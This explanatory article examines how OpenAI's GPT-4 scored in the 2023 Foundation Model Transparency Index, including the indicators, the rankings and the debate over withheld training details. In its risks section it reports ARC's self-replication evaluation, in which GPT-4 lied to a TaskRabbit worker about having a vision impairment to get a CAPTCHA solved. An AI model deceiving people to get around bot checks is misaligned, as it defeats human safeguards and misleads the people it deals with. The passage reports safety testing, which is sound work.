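# OpenAI and GPT-4 in the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index

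## How the index was made and where OpenAI ranked

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a scorecard of how much AI companies tell the public about their main models. Eight researchers from Stanford University, MIT and Princeton University published its first edition on October 18, 2023. They checked ten companies against 100 yes-or-no criteria and gave one point for each criterion a company met. OpenAI, which they judged on its model GPT-4, came third with 48 points. Meta came first with 54, and the average score was 37.

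A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, which takes in text and images and produces text. Khan Academy built a tutoring program on it, and Morgan Stanley built an internal chatbot. Outside developers use GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model and receive its output. OpenAI does not release the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up.

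OpenAI published two documents about GPT-4 that became main sources for the scoring. In the technical report, it presented the model's abilities and test results but declined to give details of how it had built the model, citing competition and safety. In the system card, it described GPT-4's risks and the measures it had taken against them.

That refusal was part of the case for having an index. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, used GPT-4 as their example of the field's growing secrecy. They feared the field would repeat the history of social media companies, which had disclosed little about how they moderated posts and shared user data. They linked that secrecy to the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal and the massacres of Rohingya in Myanmar. The launch article, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023),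 raises more everyday concerns. A business cannot tell whether it is safe to build on a model it knows little about, academics cannot rely on such a model for research, and a user who is harmed may not know how to seek redress.

Rishi Bommasani, then a doctoral candidate at Stanford, led the project with Kevin Klyman, a master's student there. Percy Liang, who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), advised them. They wanted to change companies' conduct as well as record it, by publishing side-by-side scores that would give each company a reason to catch up with its rivals and definitions that lawmakers could use. They modeled the index on composite indexes from the social sciences, such as the UN's Human Development Index, which combines several measurements into one number per country.

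### The 100 indicators

The researchers call each criterion an indicator. They drew the indicators from earlier research and from public concerns about AI and other digital technologies, and consulted outside researchers before settling on 100. The indicators fall into three domains.

The upstream domain (32 indicators) covers what goes into building a model: data, human labor, computing power and methods. One indicator is whether the developer discloses the amount and type of hardware it used. To earn the point, it must give the number of chips as well as their name, as in "800 NVIDIA H100 GPUs". The model domain (33) covers the model itself, including its size, abilities, risks and safeguards. One indicator is whether the developer demonstrates more than one of the model's abilities with examples that a person without technical training can follow. The downstream domain (35) covers how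 the developer distributes and governs the model, how people use it and how it affects them. One indicator is whether the developer discloses a way for users to appeal a finding that they broke its usage policy, the rules on what they may do with the model. The domains divide into 23 subdomains, such as Compute and Usage Policy.

A company may be open about one model and secretive about another, so the team judged each company on a single flagship model, the one they considered its most prominent or capable. OpenAI's 48 points therefore describe only its disclosures about GPT-4. OpenAI had released the weights of its speech model Whisper and many details of how it was made, and Whisper would presumably have scored much better upstream than GPT-4 did. The team also left out GPT-4V, which OpenAI released in September 2023, after they had finished their analysis.

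Bommasani and colleagues picked the ten companies for their influence, variety and standing as established firms whose progress others could follow over time. Seven of the ten are based in the United States. They considered some East Asian developers important enough to include, but those developers had often published too little to be scored. OpenAI therefore ranked third among companies that had all published enough for scoring.

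### From search to final score

The researchers used only information that the developers had made public by September 15, 2023. They accepted that customers or governments might know more, but they wanted to assess what the public could find out. For each company they compiled a set of core documents, which for OpenAI included the technical report, system card, usage policies and API documentation. They also ran Google searches limited to the company's website and read the first ten results for each keyword. To look for GPT-4's energy use, for instance, they searched OpenAI's site for the model's name and "energy". Stanford HAI quoted Klyman as saying that if a search this rigorous found nothing on an indicator, the company had not been transparent about it.

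Two researchers then independently scored each company 0 or 1 on each indicator and noted their source and reasoning. They gave a point only for an explicit statement. A company could generally also earn a point by stating that it did not engage in the practice in question.

The points reward disclosure and take no account of good conduct. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that announces it pays its data workers one cent an hour. It would get the point for wages, and a company that paid $20 an hour without publishing the fact would not. In gray areas the scorers leaned toward the company and usually rounded what looked like half a point up to a full one, so the totals are, if anything, a little high. (Critics later disputed whether a count of this kind measures transparency at all.)

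The two scorers agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 pairs of company and indicator. People who mark zeros and ones will often agree by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers' kappa was 0.67, which is conventionally considered substantial. It implies that chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement. The scorers differed on roughly 148 pairs, generally because one had overlooked a relevant passage or they had interpreted the details of an indicator differently. They resolved these disagreements through discussion.

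The team then sent each company its 100 scores, with sources and reasons, and allowed two business weeks for objections. Companies could cite only information that was already public on September 15. All ten replied, and eight contested particular scores: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Hugging Face, Inflection, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI. On average, these eight challenged 8.75 scores each and gained a net 1.25 points. The team had promised to keep the correspondence private and published only the averages, so OpenAI's own gain is unknown.

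Several authors disclosed past ties to companies in the ranking. Bommasani and Shayne Longpre had contributed to BLOOM, the model from which Hugging Face's entry derives, and Sayash Kapoor had worked at Meta until 2020. None listed a tie to OpenAI itself, though Liang had consulted for Microsoft, one of OpenAI's backers, until May 2023. Apart from the double scoring, the main protection against bias is that the team published the source and justification for every score, so anyone can check the scores.

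The final score is the sum of the points, and all indicators count equally, so naming the owner of the hardware adds as much to the score as disclosing the size of the model.

### The ranking

Bommasani and colleagues published the domain results as percentages, which are converted to points below. "Open" means that the public can download the flagship model's weights, and "closed" means that it cannot.

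| Developer | Flagship model | Release | Upstream (of 32) | Model (of 33) | Downstream (of 35) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 | Open | 14 | 22 | 18 | 54 |
| Hugging Face | BLOOMZ | Open | 21 | 16 | 16 | 53 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Closed | 7 | 20 | 21 | 48 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 | Open | 16 | 13 | 18 | 47 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | Closed | 6 | 15 | 19 | 40 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | Closed | 5 | 15 | 16 | 36 |
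| Cohere | Command | Closed | 3 | 16 | 15 | 34 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | Closed | 0 | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| Inflection | Inflection-1 | Closed | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Amazon | Titan Text | Closed | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

No company came close to meeting all 100 indicators, but 82 were each met by at least one company, so competitors already disclosed most of what the researchers asked for.

OpenAI ranked first of the ten companies downstream and second on the model, well above the respective averages of 15.7 and 14.1 points. It did less well upstream, where it ranked fourth with 7 points, just below the average of 7.2.

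OpenAI scored highest of the seven closed developers in every domain, although it beat Google by only a point upstream. The closed developers disclosed very little about how they built their models, averaging 9% of the upstream points against 53% for the three open developers. The gaps were much narrower on the model (39% against 51%) and downstream (43% against 49%). The downstream figures are more surprising, because a company that keeps its model behind an API can more easily see how people use it and could report more about that use. On average, the closed developers did not report more. OpenAI, however, outscored all three open developers downstream.

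The open developers also had the higher average in 15 of the 23 subdomains. (Bommasani and colleagues give 17 in their summary of findings and 15 in their detailed analysis; the scores support 15.) The closed developers were ahead in seven, including Capabilities, Risks and Usage Policy, and the two groups tied in one. The index covered only three open developers, and the researchers warned against extending the result to open developers in general, since they had assessed some of the best-resourced ones. BLOOMZ is also unusual because it came out of BigScience, a year-long open collaboration that Hugging Face led, and volunteers provided data for it. This helps explain why Hugging Face could disclose so much about data and labor.

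OpenAI finished one point ahead of Stability AI. It scored nine points lower upstream, but seven higher on the model and three higher downstream. On the model, OpenAI led by three points each in Capabilities, Risks and Model Mitigations (the safeguards a developer builds into a model) and by one in Trustworthiness. Stability AI offset three of those points by disclosing its model's components and architecture and releasing its weights. Most of OpenAI's downstream advantage came from fuller policies on what users and the model may do.

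OpenAI and Stability AI had similar totals but disclosed very different things. OpenAI scored on 18 indicators where Stability AI did not, and Stability AI on 17 where OpenAI did not. Third and fourth place are best read as a tie, because the two scorers initially disagreed on about 15 indicators per company, and the average gain from contesting scores was larger than OpenAI's one-point lead. OpenAI's eight-point lead over Google looks more secure.

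OpenAI's pattern of disclosure was much closer to Anthropic's. The researchers compared companies by the share of the 100 indicators on which both got the same score, whether that was 1 or 0. For OpenAI and Anthropic this share was 80%, one of the higher figures in the index. Given their totals of 48 and 36, both companies scored on 32 indicators, neither scored on 48, only OpenAI scored on 16 and only Anthropic scored on 4. More than half of the agreement therefore comes from indicators that both companies missed. The measure also doesn't reflect how much detail the companies gave, since a bare disclosure and a thorough one both count as 1. Even the least similar pair agreed on 54% of the indicators.

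### Two other figures for GPT-4

The 47% shown for GPT-4 at the bottom of the paper's chart of 13 large subdomains is the average of the model's 13 percentages, not its overall score. Those percentages range from 14% in Data Labor, Compute and Impact to 100% in Capabilities. The official summary, Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), also includes the subdomain breakdown.

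Such an average differs from the score in two ways. It weights every subdomain equally, so one point in Feedback, which has three indicators, moves the average by about 2.6 percentage points, while one point in Data, which has ten, moves it by about 0.8. It also leaves out ten smaller subdomains with 24 indicators in total, and OpenAI scored on 15 of those indicators. The average and the score are further apart for some other companies, such as Meta, whose average in the chart is 57% and whose score is 54.

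Press reports from the day of the launch also differ on the scores. Anna Tong of Reuters reported 47 for GPT-4, 53 for Llama 2 and 11 for Amazon's Titan, each one point below the total in the paper. SiliconANGLE's *Stanford’s AI transparency index shows foundational models are shrouded in secrecy* gives 48 for GPT-4 and 54 for Llama 2, which match the paper.

Tong cannot have taken the numbers from the chart of 13 subdomains, where Meta has 57% and Amazon 13%. The gap is one point for all three companies, so it may come from a late change to a single indicator on which they all scored, but this is a guess. Tong gave no reason for the lower figures, and Bommasani and colleagues do not mention them in the paper. The journal version, *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), kept the higher totals, with a top score of 54, a mean of 37 and a low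 of 12.

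## What OpenAI disclosed about building GPT-4

OpenAI earned 7 of the 32 upstream points, and it had already announced that it would withhold much of the information required for the other 25. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to give further details of GPT-4's architecture and size, training hardware and computing power, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It planned to share more with some third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness. Sharing information privately could not earn points because the index counts only public information.

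Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, expanded on these reasons the day after GPT-4's release. In *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, an article for The Verge, Vincent quotes him as saying that GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a very long time to develop and that many other companies wanted to do the same. Sutskever called safety "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change as models became more capable of harm.

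Some observers suspected a third reason, legal liability for training on copyrighted text. When Vincent asked about this, Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the model's size. He did not answer when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data. Mollman (2023) also raised the legal explanation in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, and pointed to a lawsuit artists had brought against three AI startups over image generators, including Stability AI's Stable Diffusion.

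The table below sorts the upstream indicators by who met them, using the October 2023 scores.

| Subdomain | OpenAI's score | Met by OpenAI | Missed by OpenAI, met by a closed rival | Missed by OpenAI, met only by open developers | Met by no developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 2 of 10 | Curation; harmful data filtration | Size; augmentation | Sources; source selection | Creators; copyright status; license status; personal information |
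| Data Labor | 1 of 7 | Labor protections | Wages; instructions | Use of human labor; employer; location; third-party partners | None |
| Data Access | 0 of 2 | None | None | Access through queries; direct access | None |
| Compute | 1 of 7 | Hardware owner | None | Development time; hardware; energy; carbon emissions | Compute usage; broader environmental impact |
| Methods | 2 of 4 | Model stages; model objectives | Core frameworks; additional dependencies | None | None |
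| Data Mitigations | 1 of 2 | Privacy | None | Copyright | None |
| Total | 7 of 32 | 7 | 6 | 13 | 6 |

### How OpenAI earned its seven points

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the GPT-4 report from the index's second edition in May 2024, gives the scorers' reasons. All 32 of its upstream scores match those from October 2023, and none relies on a new disclosure, so the reasons should also apply to the first edition.

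Six of the seven points come from the system card, and the seventh comes from an acknowledgment in both the system card and the technical report. So OpenAI disclosed most of this information about building GPT-4 while explaining how it had tried to make the model safer.

The point for harmful data filtration is an example. OpenAI removed documents from the training data that were likely to contain "inappropriate erotic content". It found them with a word list and with classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories. It did not publish the list or report how much text it had removed. The indicator requires only a description of the filter, so this was enough. (OpenAI later described much broader filtering. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) also covers hateful content, violence, child sexual abuse material and information relevant to chemical, biological, radiological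 and nuclear weapons.)

The same passage probably helped OpenAI earn the point for data curation, which covers the steps a developer takes to modify its data sources. The scorers cited the section of the system card that contains the filter without naming a particular step. That section also explains how OpenAI sorted prompts for later training, but the filter is the only step it describes for the original training text. *Dolma* (2024), a paper about an openly published training dataset, looked for OpenAI's disclosures about GPT-4's training text and found nothing on its size, quality filtering or the removal of duplicates.

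OpenAI listed several privacy measures, such as training the model to reject requests that could violate someone's privacy and monitoring users' attempts to make such requests. Only one concerned the training data: "removing personal information from the training dataset where feasible". OpenAI did not explain how it found such information or how often removal was feasible.

OpenAI earned the point for hardware owner by disclosing even less. It thanked Microsoft Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, for "supporting model training with infrastructure design and management". The scorers wrote only "Microsoft Azure" as their justification. OpenAI did not explicitly state that Microsoft owned the machines, though that is a natural reading.

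OpenAI earned the labor protections point for a footnote in which it wrote that the people who labeled its data could opt out of unpleasant tasks, received a market wage and had ways to raise objections. Those who handled disturbing material had mandatory breaks and could view it blurred or in grayscale. OpenAI was the only one of the ten developers to earn this point. It did not earn the separate point for wages by writing that workers received a "market wage".

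OpenAI disclosed the most substance on methods, despite its stated refusal to describe the training method. The system card sets out the following stages:

1. In pre-training, GPT-4 learned to predict the next word in a large body of text.
2. Human trainers wrote examples of good responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 to imitate them.
3. Trainers ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly a person would rate a response.
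4. OpenAI then trained GPT-4 to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. Steps 2 to 4 together are known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).
5. During step 4, a version of GPT-4 also graded some responses against written rules, for example on whether the model had properly refused a harmful request. These grades served as an additional reward.

This account earned OpenAI the points for model stages and model objectives (the purpose of each stage). It omits the data, quantities and settings needed to reproduce GPT-4, and a later critic argued that GPT-4 deserved no points for methods.

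### Examples of the points it missed

For 11 of the 25 missed points, the scorers cited OpenAI's refusal to disclose details in the technical report, and for another seven they wrote only "Not disclosed". But several zeros depended on the exact wording of the indicators.

OpenAI described its data sources as "publicly available data (such as internet data)" and data licensed from third parties. The scoring note requires a meaningful breakdown, such as named websites, databases or providers, and rules out phrases like "sourced from the Internet" and "licensed sources", which are almost exactly what OpenAI wrote. The company did identify one source, a set of grade-school math problems called GSM-8K, because it had to explain why the model's score on that test was not a clean comparison. GSM-8K made up only a tiny fraction of the training data. OpenAI also missed the points for license status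 and personal information because it gave no breakdown.

The zero for use of human labor is more debatable. This indicator covers which phases of the data pipeline involved human labor, and under its note "a reasonable best-effort description" earns the point. The scorers agreed that OpenAI had described human labor but found it unclear which phases the description covered. Yet the system card places the trainers' examples and rankings after pre-training, and it mentions human reviewers who helped sort prompts into categories. It does not specify whether people also worked on the pre-training data. The scorers usually favored the company in gray areas, so they could reasonably have awarded this point.

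The scorers could have done the same for data augmentation, where the note gives synthetic data as an example. They thought it unclear whether OpenAI had augmented its data, but the system card describes model-written prompts and a procedure in which GPT-4 corrected its own false statements to create training examples. These two zeros roughly offset the generous points for hardware owner and data curation, so OpenAI's score would probably stay near 7 under a stricter or looser reading.

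OpenAI's refusal is clearest on compute usage. The indicator asks for the number of calculations used to build the model, to one significant figure, as in 5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. OpenAI published only relative amounts. It wanted to show that it could predict GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, and it fitted their results to this formula:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the model's final prediction error, C is the amount of compute used in training, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the smaller models. OpenAI reported that the formula accurately predicted GPT-4's error from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. But its charts show compute only relative to GPT-4's, which is set to 1, so they would look the same whether GPT-4 was trained with 10²⁴ operations or 10²⁶.

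OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, but without a starting date this did not reveal how long development took.

### Testing the competition argument

If OpenAI withheld information because publishing it would help competitors, those competitors would probably withhold the same things. Bommasani and colleagues argue that disclosing something is unlikely to seriously harm a company if its rivals already disclose it. Comparing companies' upstream scores gives a rough test of whether this applies to OpenAI.

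No developer earned 6 of the 25 points that OpenAI missed, and at least one developer earned each of the other 19. (In their text, Bommasani and colleagues list copyright mitigations among the six, but their table of scores gives Hugging Face that point and shows personal information as the sixth. The 25% average they report for Data Mitigations agrees with the table.)

The open developers are an imperfect comparison, because a company that gives away its model's weights has less reason to guard how it made them. The other closed developers are closer to OpenAI's position, and they earned 6 of the 19 points:

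- Cohere disclosed the size of its dataset.
- Google disclosed how it augmented its data and which core software frameworks it used.
- Anthropic disclosed the wages of its data workers and the instructions it gave them.
- Google and Anthropic both met the indicator on additional dependencies, which asks what else the model needed besides data, computing power and code.

Had OpenAI matched these disclosures, it would have scored 54 and tied with Meta for first place.

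The competition argument therefore looks weak for at least some of what OpenAI withheld. It is weakest for wages, since a rival would learn very little from them about how to build GPT-4. Instructions to data workers are more sensitive because they could reveal how a company shapes its model's behavior, but Anthropic met that indicator while competing in the same market. Dataset size is harder to judge, because Cohere may have had less to lose by publishing it than OpenAI, which reported that GPT-4 outperformed existing language models on every standard benchmark it had tested.

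The test is inconclusive for computing power and data sources. The only Compute point any closed developer earned was for naming the hardware's owner. Meta disclosed its energy use and Stability AI its hardware, but both had released their models' weights. Only Hugging Face met the indicator on data sources, for a model that came out of a research collaboration. The closed developers might have stayed silent because this information was commercially valuable, because they feared lawsuits over their data (a possibility Bommasani and colleagues raise), or because nobody had pressed them to publish. The index also did not measure whether any company had lost business by disclosing information, so even the six matching cases are only suggestive.

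### The safety argument

OpenAI's other reason was safety. Sutskever argued that powerful models would eventually make it easy to cause great harm, so developers should not reveal how to build them. On this view, publishing how GPT-4 was built would have helped careless or malicious developers as well as ordinary competitors. Rivals' disclosures are less useful for testing this reason, because a company may publish something dangerous without suffering for it.

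In the system card, OpenAI described a related concern, which it called "acceleration risk", that a race between developers would lower safety standards and speed up AI development. It asked forecasters how different choices about GPT-4's release might affect this risk, and they predicted that a further six-month delay and quieter publicity would reduce it. OpenAI did not report asking them about technical secrecy, but secrecy could also reduce the risk, since a detailed account of GPT-4's training would have made it easier for others to catch up.

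This is a serious argument for withholding the architecture, training settings and perhaps the amount of compute, but it gives little reason not to disclose wages, the names of labor contractors or the copyright status of the data. Secrecy also creates safety risks. Ben Schmidt of the data-mapping company Nomic AI told Vincent that without knowing the training data, people could not easily judge where GPT-4 would fail. He compared it to a self-driving car that had never been trained in snow. Sutskever agreed that wider study of models would be useful, and Vincent reported that OpenAI gave some research institutions access to its systems for that purpose.

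Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for sharing so little. But she objected to individual companies making these decisions alone, and wanted independent third parties to play a larger role in examining the risks.

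## What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 and its use

OpenAI earned 41 of its 48 points in the other two domains. It disclosed little about how it built GPT-4 (7 of 32 points upstream) but wrote at length about the model's capabilities, its risks and what users were allowed to do with it. The averages and highest scores below cover all ten developers.

| Subdomain | OpenAI | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
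| **Model** | **20 of 33** | **14.1** | **22** |
| Model Basics | 3 of 6 | 3.8 | 6 |
| Model Access | 2 of 3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Capabilities | 5 of 5 | 3.1 | 5 |
| Limitations | 2 of 3 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Risks | 4 of 7 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Model Mitigations | 3 of 5 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Trustworthiness | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Inference | 0 of 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| **Downstream** | **21 of 35** | **15.7** | **21** |
| Distribution | 4 of 7 | 4.1 | 5 |
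| Usage Policy | 4 of 5 | 2.2 | 4 |
| Model Behavior Policy | 2 of 3 | 0.7 | 2 |
| User Interface | 2 of 2 | 1.7 | 2 |
| User Data Protection | 2 of 3 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Model Updates | 3 of 3 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Feedback | 1 of 3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Impact | 1 of 7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Downstream Documentation | 2 of 2 | 1.4 | 2 |

OpenAI's lead over the average came from a few subdomains. In the model domain, it scored 5.9 points above average. This equals its combined lead in Capabilities, Risks and Model Mitigations, because its small leads and deficits in the other model subdomains cancel out. In the downstream domain, it scored 5.3 points above average, and 4.2 of those points came from the two policy subdomains and Model Updates.

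The scorers' reasons again come from Stanford CRFM's May 2024 report on GPT-4. Of its 68 model and downstream scores, 67 match those from October 2023, and none of the 67 relies on a new disclosure. The score that differs concerns the detection of machine-generated text.

### Size, architecture and access

OpenAI also lost points in Model Basics, where it scored below average, because it refused to describe how it built GPT-4. It missed the points for the model's size, components and architecture. It earned two points for stating the model's types of input and output, and one for gathering key information in the technical report and system card.

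The size indicator requires developers to disclose a model's number of parameters, or weights, to one significant figure, such as 500 billion, but only Meta and Hugging Face did so. Only the three open developers listed their models' components, or separate parts, such as the part of an image generator that processes the user's text.

Companies were less secretive about architecture, the overall structure of the model, since Google and Anthropic both earned the point. Under the scoring note, any clear description is enough, even an incomplete one. OpenAI called GPT-4 a "Transformer-style model", a reference to the type of neural network behind most large language models, but the scorers evidently did not count this label as a description.

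OpenAI did better on access. It earned one point for letting outsiders send requests to GPT-4 through the API and another for its researcher access program. To earn the second point, a developer must disclose where outsiders can apply, how it chooses among them and how soon it will decide. OpenAI had an application form, some discussion of its criteria and a stated wait of four to six weeks for a decision. Bommasani and colleagues contrasted this with other closed developers, whose forms often did not explain how the company would judge requests. (Their text names only OpenAI and the three open developers as earning this point, but their table of scores also gives it to Cohere, whose total depends on it.)

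In a later version of its *Researcher Access Program application*, OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits for its publicly available models. Successful applicants can therefore use the models more cheaply but don't get a closer look at how they work. OpenAI encourages early-stage researchers to apply, especially those with few resources, and lists topics such as fairness and misuse. It reviews applications once every three months, and credits now arrive four to six weeks after its decision. The terms may have been different in 2023.

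OpenAI missed the third access point because it did not release GPT-4's weights.

### Capabilities and limitations

OpenAI was the only developer to earn all five points for capabilities. It described and demonstrated several of GPT-4's abilities on the product page. In the technical report, it published results on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 answered 86.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Anyone can obtain these benchmarks, so the scorers assumed that outsiders could repeat the tests. They found OpenAI less clear about where it got some of the human exams it also gave GPT-4.

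The point for third-party evaluation has the weakest support of the five. For the Advanced Placement exams, taken by American high school students, the scorers cited "qualified third-party contractors". For the bar exam, they cited the legal technology company Casetext and Stanford's CodeX center. The index defines a third party as significantly or fully independent of the developer, and contractors are not clearly independent of the company that pays them.

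OpenAI also listed GPT-4's limitations, including that it "hallucinates", or makes up facts, can handle only a limited amount of text at once and does not learn from experience. OpenAI earned one point for this list and another because outsiders could test the limitations through the API. It missed the point for demonstrating them, which only Cohere earned. That indicator requires demonstrations of several limitations, and the technical report contains one clear example. Asked about a singer named Elvis who was the son of an actor, GPT-4 chose Presley instead of Perkins, the right answer.

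OpenAI scored no points for Inference, which covers the time and computing power a model needs to produce its output. Hugging Face earned a point there by reporting how long BLOOMZ took to generate 100 tokens (short pieces of text) on a particular chip. A similar figure for GPT-4 might have helped outsiders estimate the model's size, though OpenAI did not give this as a reason for not disclosing one.

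### Risks and safeguards

OpenAI and Meta shared the highest scores for Risks and for Model Mitigations, and they were the only developers to demonstrate either with examples. In the system card, OpenAI showed harmful requests beside the answers of two versions of GPT-4, an early one with few safeguards and the one it released. When asked how to launder money undetected, the early version produced a detailed plan and the released version refused. OpenAI acknowledged cherry-picking the examples, but it included a failure in which the released version still expressed dislike of Jewish people when asked to disguise an antisemitic statement.

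OpenAI also measured how well its safeguards worked. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content and followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive topics such as medical advice. On RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of prompts for testing whether models produce abusive text, GPT-4 did so 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

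These results earned the point for evaluating mitigations, but the scorers withheld the point for reproducibility because they found no information about the test data. That was a little strict, because RealToxicityPrompts is public, as is TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. OpenAI reported large improvements on TruthfulQA after training with human feedback. But outsiders could not have repeated a comparison of GPT-4 with and without its safeguards, because they had no access to the early version. The scorers withheld the point for third-party evaluation of mitigations for this reason. No developer earned the point for reproducibility or the point for third-party evaluation.

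The scorers credited OpenAI for independent testing of risks because the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, had examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. In one task, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

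ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own. But it did not have the final version of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune the model (train it further) for the task. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and experiment with fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the released model. These gaps did not affect the score, because a developer earns this point if an independent party has evaluated the model's risks and published the results, and the developer refers to them.

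OpenAI earned neither of the two points for evaluating unintentional harms such as bias and toxicity, while Google and Meta earned both. It had measured how often GPT-4 mishandled sensitive requests, but the scorers did not consider the evaluation rigorous or reproducible because OpenAI gave too little detail about the prompts. Its toxicity result was not enough by itself because the indicator requires evaluations of more than one unintentional harm.

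### Reproducible but not rigorous

For five subjects, the index has one indicator for whether the developer rigorously evaluated the model and another for whether outsiders could reproduce the evaluation. Across the five subjects and ten developers, only OpenAI earned the second point without the first, and only for intentional harms such as fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks.

OpenAI earned the point for reproducible evaluations but not the one for rigorous evaluations, because the definition of reproducibility does not require rigor. A rigorous evaluation must precisely quantify the model's behavior, and the developer must cover several risks and report the results by the time it releases the model. Stanford CRFM's scorers found some evaluation in an appendix to the system card but judged it "neither quantitative nor sufficiently rigorous". A reproducible evaluation needs a clear enough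 procedure and test data that outsiders can obtain or closely imitate. The scorers gave OpenAI this point because it had published the prompts.

The two scores are therefore compatible, but the point for reproducibility was generous. The procedure must be clear enough to resolve any discrepancy between an outsider's results and the developer's, and discrepancies are hard to identify when the developer has published no numbers. No other developer earned this point, and without it OpenAI would have tied with Stability AI at 47.

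OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4's calibration had the opposite outcome. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that for every level of confidence p:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration by grouping its answers to MMLU questions by the probability the model had assigned to them and plotting the share that was correct in each group. For example, about 80% of the answers to which a well-calibrated model assigns a probability of 80% should be correct. GPT-4 was highly calibrated after pre-training, but later training with human feedback made its calibration significantly worse.

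This unflattering quantitative result earned OpenAI the point for evaluating trustworthiness. But OpenAI described the questions only as a subset of MMLU, and the scorers did not award the point for reproducibility because they found too little information about the data. Cohere and AI21 Labs earned both points because their models had results on HELM, a public benchmark.

### Rules for users and for the model

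OpenAI had the highest score of the ten for Usage Policy. It earned its four points as follows:

- **Who may use GPT-4:** OpenAI published a list of supported countries, which implied that people elsewhere could not use it.
- **What they may use it for:** The usage policies listed prohibited uses and extra requirements for some others. They ruled out high-risk government decisions, such as those in policing and asylum, for example. All ten developers earned this point.
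- **How OpenAI enforces the rules:** Reviewers and automated systems look for violations. Users who repeatedly break the rules may receive a warning, a temporary suspension or, in severe cases, a ban.
- **How users can appeal:** ChatGPT offered a way to appeal when it detected a clear violation of the content policy. Only Inflection also earned this point.

The point OpenAI missed was for telling users why it had acted against them, including which rule they had broken and when. The scorers found no information on this, though OpenAI may have given reasons in practice. Google and Inflection earned the point. The omission makes the appeals process less useful, because users can't easily contest a decision without knowing the reason for it.

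OpenAI also earned two of three points for its model behavior policy, which sets out what the model itself may and may not do. It had published guidelines on ChatGPT's behavior and explained that it had trained GPT-4 to refuse some requests that broke the usage policies. It did not earn the third point, for disclosing how it enforced the behavior policy, because the scorers found it unclear how OpenAI turned the policy into refusals.

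That zero is debatable. In the system card, OpenAI published in full several sets of rules that a version of GPT-4 used to grade responses during training. One set distinguishes a plain refusal from an answer that contains disallowed content. The rules show in fair detail how OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests under its policy, but OpenAI disclosed less about what it would do if the released model broke the policy, which the indicator also covers.

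### Distribution, updates and impact

OpenAI's scores varied widely across the downstream subdomains. It scored slightly below average in Distribution. It named the channels through which people could use GPT-4 and described how more than 50 outside experts had tested the model before release. But it did not explain how it had decided that GPT-4 was ready, and the scorers found no license for the model. It also did not earn the point for disclosing a way to detect text generated by GPT-4. OpenAI had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate, and it earned this point in the second edition by reporting the withdrawal and the reason for it.

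OpenAI earned full marks for Model Updates because of its documentation for software developers. The name "gpt-4" in the API referred to the latest version, but developers could instead choose a fixed version and keep using it for at least three months after an update. OpenAI also published a change log and instructions for moving to newer versions. Companies that sell access to software routinely provide such documentation. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, objected that the index really measures how well a company documents a commercial product.

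OpenAI had to do very little to earn some of its other points. It earned the point for usage disclaimers because the ChatGPT sign-up page linked to the terms of service, which linked to the usage policies. All ten developers had identical scores in User Data Protection. Nine of the ten, including OpenAI, earned a single point for Feedback by giving people a way to report problems. None published a summary of the feedback they received or of government inquiries, such as requests for user data.

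Developers earned a smaller share of the points for Impact than for any other subdomain except Inference. OpenAI earned one Impact point, for describing how it monitored use of the model. The scorers based it on the same system card passage that earned the point for enforcing the usage policy. They found no usage statistics report and nothing on the number of applications built on GPT-4, the industries or countries in which people used it, the number of people affected, or any way for users to seek redress for harm.

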